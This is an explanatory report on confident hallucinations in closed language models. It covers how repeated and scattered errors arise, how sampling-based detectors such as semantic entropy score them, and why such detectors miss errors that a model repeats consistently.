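# Confident hallucinations in closed language models: what detectors catch and what they miss

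## What a confident hallucination is and what an outsider can check

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a *token*), which it learns to do from an enormous body of writing. It will answer a factual question fluently whether or not it has the fact, and researchers call the resulting false answers hallucinations. A *confident hallucination* is a false factual answer that the model gives without hedging and with high certainty by some stated measure, such as a percentage it attaches to the answer. Readers easily miss these errors because nothing in the text signals doubt. Many people use *closed models*, which they can reach only through the maker's service and can't look inside. To catch errors, they need a *detector*, which is any automated procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be false, and it can use only what the service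 returns.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models each factual question three times, changing only the random seed that steers the choice of words. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times, but the right answer is football. To the question of who composed "The Mission", the three answers were "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

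The baseball answer is a *repeated error*, a false answer that the model gives in most samples of the same question. The answers about "The Mission" are a *scattered error*, which changes from one sample to the next. Darshan and colleagues call these "Ghost" and "Flickering". They group the matching answers and call the error a Ghost if the largest group holds more than half the samples. A user who asks once sees a single answer and can't tell which kind of error it is.

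Asking each question several times separates the two errors. *Self-consistency*, the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that agree with each other, is three out of three for baseball and one out of three for "The Mission". *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. The detector groups answers that mean the same thing, takes the share *p* of samples in each group, and adds up −*p* log *p* over the groups. The total is zero for baseball and log 3, about 1.1, for "The Mission", where the three answers have three different meanings. Both scores therefore flag the scattered error and miss the repeated one. Repeated errors made up 16 to 77 percent of the errors in Darshan and colleagues' data, depending on the model and the question set.

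Papers on hallucination define *confabulation* differently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change with the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows the same usage. But in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" for an error that survives every rewording of the question and every change of instruction or sampling setting, and "semantic illusion" for one that some such change corrects. Yarin Gal is an author of both the 2024 and 2026 papers. Under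 the later definition, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, since resampling sometimes produces the right target. The two senses aren't exact opposites, because a model that gives ten different wrong answers to ten phrasings still confabulates in Kim and colleagues' sense. "Scattered" and "repeated" are safer terms because they describe only what the samples look like.

### Three things called confidence

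Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) agree in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reasoning that an appropriately hedged error is only a hypothesis for the reader to weigh. But when Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, they found that only 35 percent defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

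"Confident" can also mean several things. It can describe the wording of an answer, which may be assertive ("It's baseball") or hedged ("It's probably baseball"). *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by having a second model read the answer and score its hedges. Confidence can also be the percentage a model states when the user asks for one. Or it can be the agreement across samples, which is self-consistency again and doesn't rely on what the model reports about itself.

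An answer can be high on one of these and low on another. A model could say without hedging that James Horner composed "The Mission", state 95 percent confidence, and name a different composer when asked again. It could also answer "baseball" ten times out of ten but say "I think" each time.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how well wording tracks agreement among a model's responses. They used 11 sets of questions and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they collected the sentences in which a model used it, sampled further responses, and averaged the share that did not contradict the sentence. This average is the phrase's typical level of agreement for that model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the level measured on one set of questions was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on fresh questions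 from the same set and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set, so a phrase such as "I think" did not have a steady meaning. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but for many of them much of that order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from how consistently it repeats an answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions, requested a confidence figure with each answer, and then sampled three more answers per question. They later dropped one question because its answer is disputed. On the other 99, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. For both models, stated confidence distinguished right answers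 from wrong ones better than agreement between samples did, but each model made too few errors to show how much better.

Confidence can also mean the probability that the model computed for the tokens it wrote. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with stated confidence in 30 open models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same answers. A claim that a model was "90 percent sure" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the figure was obtained.

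### What a closed model exposes

An outsider can always see the text a closed model produces, but not its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while writing) or its training data. That means they can't check whether the training data included the fact in question.

Outsiders can sometimes get token probabilities, depending on the model and the date. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, states that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In a thread on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error message to expect from GPT-5 models, which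 says token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them by turning reasoning off, but loses them again when requesting output in a fixed format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" but no "none", so that workaround seems unavailable for the newer model. Control over resampling also depends on the service. Meyer and colleagues could not set the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, on Claude Sonnet 5.

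Detectors sort naturally by the access they need:

- **Text only.** The user can resample the model, rephrase the question or ask the model how sure it is. A *cross-model check* compares the answer with the answers that other models give to the same question. An *evidence check* tests its claims against documents that someone has retrieved or supplied.
- **Token probabilities.** The simplest detector here averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer and treats a low average as a warning.
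- **Internal activity.** Probes, which are small classifiers, read the activations for signs of error. Only the maker can run them on a closed model.

In *Mycelium*, a survey of detection methods, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call methods that use only text black-box and all others white-box. They classify semantic entropy as white-box, which is correct for the standard version because it weights each meaning by token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a version that counts sampled answers instead, which needs only text and did about as well. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that outsiders can use only text-only methods on many commercial models.

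Text-only checks differ in what they compare the answer with. Belikova and Rykov caution that consistency is only an indirect proxy for factual support, and the same applies to agreement between models. Several separately trained models may give the same false answer to the same question, which is a *shared misconception*. The share of questions on which all the models in a comparison agree on one wrong answer is the *shared-error floor*, and a cross-model check among those models will miss errors on at least that share of questions. Evidence checks compare the answer with documents from outside the models, but their results depend on those documents.

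### Honesty and truth

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness in language models. A model is honest when its output matches its own internal knowledge, and truthful when its output matches the facts of the world. Suppose a developer trains a model on texts that say Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. Answering "Lincoln" would then be honest but false, while answering "Washington" because the user seems to want that would be true but dishonest. Yang and colleagues call the honest but false answer a *faithful hallucination*. They think only outside knowledge or editing the model can remove it, since the model is already reporting what it learned.

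Belief is hard to define for a program, and nobody can observe it in a closed model, so researchers use behaviour as a stand-in. Yona and colleagues treat a model's expressed confidence as honest if the model would likely give the same answer when asked again. By that standard, the baseball answer is entirely honest if the model gives it without hedging, and they call such errors "honest mistakes". Yang and colleagues' experiments instead count a question as known when the model answers it *correctly* often enough, which fits poorly with their own definition. A model that consistently answers "Lincoln" therefore counts as not knowing, and would get credit only for saying "I don't know". This rule is sensible for someone who wants fewer false answers, but it tests whether answers are true rather than whether the model is honest.

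### The honesty gate

In this report, an *honesty gate* is a rule that releases an answer only if it passes one or more checks. The phrase has no settled meaning. Researchers mostly speak of abstention, selective prediction or guardrails, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a "safety gate". The gate uses the question, the answer and the scores from one or more detectors, and it doesn't directly measure honesty or truth. Its threshold is the most suspicion the operator will tolerate. An answer within the threshold goes to the user. The operator can block any other answer, release it with a hedge, or escalate it. In Wang and Zhang's list, escalation could mean a check against outside sources, a stronger model or a human expert.

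This example uses ten invented answers. Each answer's suspicion score is the share of twenty further samples that disagree with it, and the gate releases every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

| Answer | Suspicion score | In fact | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | right | released | released |
| 2 | 0.05 | wrong | released | released |
| 3 | 0.10 | right | released | released |
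| 4 | 0.15 | right | released | released |
| 5 | 0.20 | right | released | stopped |
| 6 | 0.25 | right | released | stopped |
| 7 | 0.30 | right | released | stopped |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | stopped | stopped |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | stopped | stopped |
| 10 | 0.85 | wrong | stopped | stopped |

*Coverage* is the share of questions whose answers a gate lets through, and *selective risk* is the share of wrong answers among those. Without a gate, three answers in ten are wrong. At a threshold of 0.40, coverage is 70 percent and selective risk is one in seven, or 14 percent. Tightening the threshold to 0.15 cuts coverage to 40 percent, and selective risk goes *up*, to one in four. The stricter gate has thrown out three more good answers and kept answer 2, which is a repeated error. (Farquhar and colleagues report the same quantity the other way round, as "rejection accuracy", the share of right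 answers among those that remain.)

*AUROC* measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. Answer 10 scores above all seven right answers, answer 8 above six and answer 2 above one, which gives 14 out of 21, or 0.67. AUROC is 0.93 for the two scattered errors (answers 10 and 8) but only 0.14 for the repeated one (answer 2), which is far worse than guessing.

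AUROC measures *discrimination*, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* depends on their values. A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches the share of answers that are right, so that 80 percent of the answers given 80 percent confidence are right. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a gate that uses this score can only release every answer or none.

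Scores can also be poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash judge its own answers in a separate call, it gave them an average 78 percent chance of being right, while 91 percent were right. The AUROC was still 0.92. Poor calibration is the easier problem to deal with, because an operator who has some answers known to be right or wrong can use them to adjust the threshold. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help when right and wrong answers all have the same score.

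## Why a model becomes certain of a false answer

Two stages of training explain why a wrong answer can score as well as a right one. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, its developer adjusts this *base model* with example answers and rewards so that it follows instructions. The model may learn the false answer in pretraining, or fail to learn the right one. Post-training affects whether the model guesses when it hasn't learned the answer, and how many different guesses it makes.

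### Falsehoods in the training text

A model can learn a falsehood the same way it learns a fact, because pretraining rewards it for matching the text whether or not the text is true. If most pages on a question contain the same mistake, that mistake is the best prediction, so the model gives it a high probability. A user who asks again draws from the same distribution and will usually see the same wrong answer. Other models trained on the same pages may give it too.

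Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of such a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if fitting their training text more closely also means fitting its mistakes more closely.

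Those results are now mostly of historical interest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists copied falsehoods ("garbage in, garbage out") as one of several sources of error, and cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A likely reason is that famous misconceptions have well-known corrections, which developers can reward the model for giving. A wrong date that three obscure websites copied from each other has no such correction, and the developers are unlikely to know about it. The copied falsehoods that survive post-training are therefore probably less like the ones in TruthfulQA and harder for users to recognise.

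### Facts that the training text rarely states

Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. They reach this conclusion by comparing the task of producing statements with the task of judging them.

Imagine a classifier that reads a statement such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and labels it valid or false. Half of its test statements come from the training text, which is all true by assumption, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do this job. Take the probability that the model gives to the statement, and label the statement valid if this is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

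err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the classifier's error rate, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to all the statements above the cutoff with their total probability in the training text.

The proof uses the classifier's two kinds of mistake, each of which means that the model has put probability on falsehoods. If the classifier accepts *k* false statements, the model gave each of them more than 1/|*E*|, for a total of more than *k*/|*E*|. If the classifier rejects true statements, some of the training text's probability lies below the cutoff, and the model's probability there must be within δ of that amount. True statements below the cutoff each have at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for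 at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability there, and the rest is on falsehoods. Adding the probability on falsehoods from both cases gives the inequality.

For birthdays, the two subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". δ should be close to zero after pretraining, because otherwise training could still lower the loss just by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. The remaining term is the difficulty of judging whether an answer is valid. A model rarely misspells words because spelling has patterns it can learn. Birthdays have no such patterns, so a model that never saw a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the others.

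The number of such gaps can be estimated from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their full theorem subtracts corrections that total about one percentage point if the model is well calibrated, each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and there are a billion training examples.

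The argument does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". But such a program fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text.

It also explains less about confident errors than it may seem to. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should spread its probability over the calendar, so it will name a different date each time. This is roughly what happened when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Each answer was worded confidently, but resampling would expose the error because the answers disagree. Asking several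 models can also expose such errors. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.

Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that come from a poor fit between the model and the task, and these vary less from sample to sample. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, so one of these wrong answers came up at least five times. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts correctly. More samples from V3 would not have helped, because the model splits the word the same way each time.

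### How post-training can narrow the answers

A base model that spreads its probability over many dates could learn in post-training to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), the version published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the same argument.

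The same grading rule can also turn a scattered error into a repeated one. Suppose that a base model gives one composer a probability of 40 percent and two others 30 percent each, and that these are also their true chances of being right. If the model samples its answer, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34 percent of the time. If it always names the first composer, it will be right 40 percent of the time. Rewarding only correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always naming the first. Before this training, two samples would agree 34 percent of the time, as often as the model was right. Afterwards, self-consistency is perfect because the samples always agree, but the model is still wrong on 60 percent of questions like this one.

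Real post-training mixes many kinds of reward, and some developers reward hedging, so the example shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. The evidence that this pressure operates in practice is weak. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, but afterward it no longer did. The charts cover only one model, which is now old, and only multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D.

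Kalai and colleagues propose grading that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so naming the first composer would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 on average, while abstaining would score zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, argues that adding a few such tests isn't enough, because models will keep learning to guess for as long as the main scoreboards reward guessing.

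### Errors on facts the model can recall

Missing facts and copied falsehoods leave out a stranger case, in which the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can produce the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort hallucinations along two axes. One is *knowledge*, whether the correct answer is stored in the model's weights. The other is *certainty*, which they take from a score such as token probability. This gives four types:

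| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the correct answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model lacks the correct answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The falsehoods in TruthfulQA belong under "uninformed guess", although the label is odd because the model learned them thoroughly. The example of Kalai's birthday also belongs in the bottom row, probably on the right.

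A model's certainty is fairly easy to score, but finding out what it knows is harder. Simhi and colleagues judged knowledge by having three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) answer trivia questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times each. The first answer used the most likely token at every step, and the other five were random samples at a moderate temperature. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer, and as unknown if none did. At most about 5 percent of questions fell in between. By this standard, the models knew about 66 percent of the answers on TriviaQA and about 32 percent on Natural Questions.

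They then asked the same models the known questions in different prompts. Some prompts asked for truthful answers, some imitated a nervous or chatty user, some contained typing errors and a story about a weak student, and some resembled ordinary requests. The models got 4 to 14 percent of the known questions wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that are "truthful and meticulously accurate".

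To check that the known and unknown groups differ, Simhi and colleagues used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They averaged the activations from correct answers and from hallucinations separately, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations on new questions. Steering adds no outside information, so it should correct an error only if the right answer is already in the model. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known facts and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown facts. The gap appeared in all three models and under every kind of prompt.

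This is decent evidence that the two groups differ on average, but it doesn't sort individual errors well. Steering left about four in five of the "known" errors uncorrected, and it corrected some errors where the model supposedly had nothing to recall. The knowledge test also included three worked examples before each question, while the later prompts included only one. Some of the switches could come from having fewer examples rather than from tone or typing errors.

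Simhi and colleagues found that in 9 to 43 percent of the hallucinations they studied, the model was certain of a false answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. These errors occurred in both base models and models trained to follow instructions, so post-training can't be their only cause. They also stayed the same across prompts more often than other hallucinations did, which makes them harder to catch by rewording the question. Methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on these errors.

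When two models both knew the answers by the six-sample test, they mostly failed on different questions. The overlap between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means they failed on exactly the same questions. These figures include all errors on known facts, whether or not the model was certain. This suggests that a second model would often answer correctly when the first is wrong, but a falsehood that is common in the training text could easily mislead both.

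These findings all come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading closed models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on larger systems in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models a short biography that fits two similar scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. In their illustrative example, the text describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because his name appears with relativity so often.

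On 2,925 questions, eight combinations of model and reasoning setting had error rates from 2.5 to 37 percent when the options were only names. When Hu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts separately, many of the models that had chosen the wrong scientist answered correctly. A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices in which an obvious association leads to the wrong option. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models suggest walking, which leaves the car at home. On this set, Gemini was wrong 3.6 percent of the time, GPT 8.8, Claude 16.2 and DeepSeek 36.4.

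Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in pretraining. In their mathematical model, a prompt brings up two competing associations, and the language model gives the wrong answer if that answer's association was common enough. But the proof assumes that the decisive detail in the prompt doesn't change how plausible the two candidates are under the model. This nearly assumes the failure the proof is meant to explain, and Hu and colleagues accept that the result may not hold when the two associations often appeared together in training. The experiments are more useful than the theorem because they show that large commercial models also make errors on facts they can state when asked directly. However, the error rates count every wrong choice, whether or not the model was certain of it.

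### How often current models guess

There is some evidence that models carry the information they would need to abstain when they lack an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured, just before each model wrote its first token, the difference between the model's score for the most likely token that begins an answer and its score for the most likely token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

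Nguyen and colleagues traced a model's choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of its components, typically about 5 percent. Some of these, in the earlier layers, make the model more likely to answer. Others act later and make it more likely to abstain, but their effect is often too weak to reverse the earlier one. A small classifier that reads these components was 12 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer or abstain. Users of a closed model can't inspect its components, so they can only count how often it answers when it should have abstained.

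The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes such counts for current models. In the article that launched its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same diagnosis as Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. Its own test subtracts points for wrong answers and none for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

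incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator excludes the questions that the model got right, so a rate of 50 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions. It does not mean that half of its answers were false.

In autumn 2026 the rates varied widely between models. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent, both at maximum reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent, both at high effort. A year earlier, Google's leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, even though its accuracy of 53 percent was the highest of the 40 models in the launch test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent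 for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So a developer can greatly reduce guessing without giving up accuracy. It is harder to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, because in October the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores.

A user can't work out from the rate alone how many false answers to expect. On the firm's overall scale, which runs from −100 to 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Opus answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly and 17 percent wrongly, and Carbon about 59 and 5 percent. If each model's decision to decline is treated as an honesty gate and partial answers are left out, Opus had a coverage of about 83 percent and a selective risk of 21 percent,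 compared with about 63 and 7 percent for Carbon. Opus gave more correct answers, but the answers it gave were about three times as likely to be false. The questions are deliberately hard, and both models would make fewer errors on everyday ones.

AA-Omniscience measures guessing, which is only part of what makes a hallucination confident. A wrong answer raises the rate by the same amount whether the model would repeat it every time or give a different one next time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent could therefore come mostly from errors that change between attempts or mostly from errors that repeat. Finding out requires asking the model each question many times.

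## Comparing a model's answers with each other

Detectors that compare a model's answers with each other sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and compute a score from how much they disagree. This requires several extra calls per question. These detectors assume that a fact the model has learned well will appear in every sample, while an invented one will change from sample to sample.

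### From samples to a score

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this assumption to build one of the first detectors for closed models. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature 0, the least varied setting. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more samples of each passage at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence in each temperature-0 passage. In the best of its five versions, a language model answers whether each of the 20 samples supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If five samples support a sentence and 15 don't, its score is 0.75.

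Human annotators found 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly false. Manakul and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds. Flagging at random would score 73. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93, and the best measure that used GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88. Another version, which replaces the language model with a small classifier that detects contradictions, scored 92.5 and needs much less computing. Increasing the number of samples from four to 20 only raised the correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of whole passages from 0.76 to 0.78.

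These passages were easy to detect because GPT-3 had invented many of them entirely. Manakul and colleagues excluded the entirely invented passages and looked for completely false sentences in the rest. SelfCheckGPT scored 53 on this task, while guessing would score 30. The score rose to 65 when they replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article.

Farquhar and colleagues made the middle step, grouping the answers, more exact with semantic entropy. Their method puts two answers in the same cluster only if each implies the other when read as an answer to the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" therefore belong together, although they share only one word. The program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer implies another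 because its judgements agreed well with people's. The score is the entropy over the clusters, SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of cluster c.

With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across five question sets and six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Entropy that counts every wording as a different answer scored 0.69. For longer texts, the method splits the text into single claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, samples new answers, and averages the entropies.

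Sorting answers by meaning can fail when correct answers differ in detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Both are right, but the year doesn't imply the day, so the method formed two clusters and raised a false alarm.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect only wrong answers that vary in meaning from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and they exclude errors learned from bad training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their tests still counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so they regard the AUROC as a lower bound for the errors the method is meant to detect. They also infer that these errors were a main category of error in the models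 they tested. Whether that holds for another model depends on how often it repeats the same wrong answer.

### When every sample is wrong

Suppose a user asks a model what year a bridge opened and samples ten answers. Four are 1931, three are 1934, two are 1929 and one is 1936. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy. The total is 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), on a scale from 0 to log 10, or 2.30. If all ten answers are 1931, there is one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0, whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1934.

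| Ten samples | Self-consistency | Pairs that disagree | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, split 4/3/2/1 | 0.4 | 35 of 45 | 1.28 |
| Two answers, split 9/1 | 0.9 | 9 of 45 | 0.33 |
| Ten identical wrong answers | 1.0 | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| Ten identical right answers | 1.0 | 0 of 45 | 0 |

No score that depends only on how the model distributes its answers can separate the last two rows. Their distributions are the same, so their scores are too, and no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

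Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem either, because it only measures the distribution of answers more precisely. If the model gives a wrong answer 80 percent of the time, three samples will all contain it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), ten samples 11 percent of the time, and 20 samples 1 percent of the time. With enough samples, the user will almost certainly see some disagreement, but they would see it just as often if the answer the model gives 80 percent of the time were right.

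Agreement among a model's answers to the same question helps detect errors to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Many errors fit this pattern, but a detector's overall performance depends on how many do not.

### Measuring the gap

Darshan and colleagues measured detection separately for repeated and scattered errors. Two of their four models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out answer and fill it in over many steps. The other two, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write from left to right like most language models. The questions came from TriviaQA; HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles; and PopQA, which asks for single facts such as a person's sport. They tested each model on 200 to 1,050 questions from each set and sampled three answers per question.

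The detector's score is the share of sample pairs that disagree. Separate AUROCs compare repeated errors and scattered errors with the questions the model got right. The ranges below cover the three question sets.

| Model | Repeated errors, share of all errors | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, scattered errors | Share under a stricter matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 0.48–0.52 | 0.90–0.96 | 20–44% |
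| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 0.34–0.51 | 0.80–0.88 | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 0.48–0.54 | 0.90–0.95 | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 0.40–0.55 | 0.84–0.93 | 37–56% |

Agreement between samples was close to useless for detecting repeated errors, with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55, but good for detecting scattered ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because samples sometimes disagree on questions the model gets right, which makes those correct answers look more suspect than repeated errors.

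An overall AUROC hides this split because it averages the AUROCs for repeated and scattered errors, weighted by how common each type is. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, the detector's AUROC was 0.51 on the 77 percent of errors that were repeated and 0.96 on the 23 percent that were scattered. The weighted average is 0.61, which matches the overall figure Darshan and colleagues report. The same detector would have a much higher overall AUROC on a model whose errors were mostly scattered, even though it would be no better at catching repeated ones.

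Darshan and colleagues warn that the comparison is partly circular. They sorted the errors by how well the samples agree and then scored them by how much the samples disagree. The two quantities correlate at −0.94 or stronger, so a large gap in AUROC between the two groups was almost guaranteed. They therefore rescored the same groups with two measures that don't reuse the sorting rule: the share of content words that differ between whole responses, and the distance between the responses' *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the first measure and 0.08–0.26 with the second, but scattered errors remained easier to detect in all 12 combinations.

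With these measures, the AUROC for repeated errors ranged from 0.46 to 0.81. So the text around a repeated answer can vary more when the answer is wrong. This signal is weak in most of the combinations, but a detector that uses only the final answer misses it entirely.

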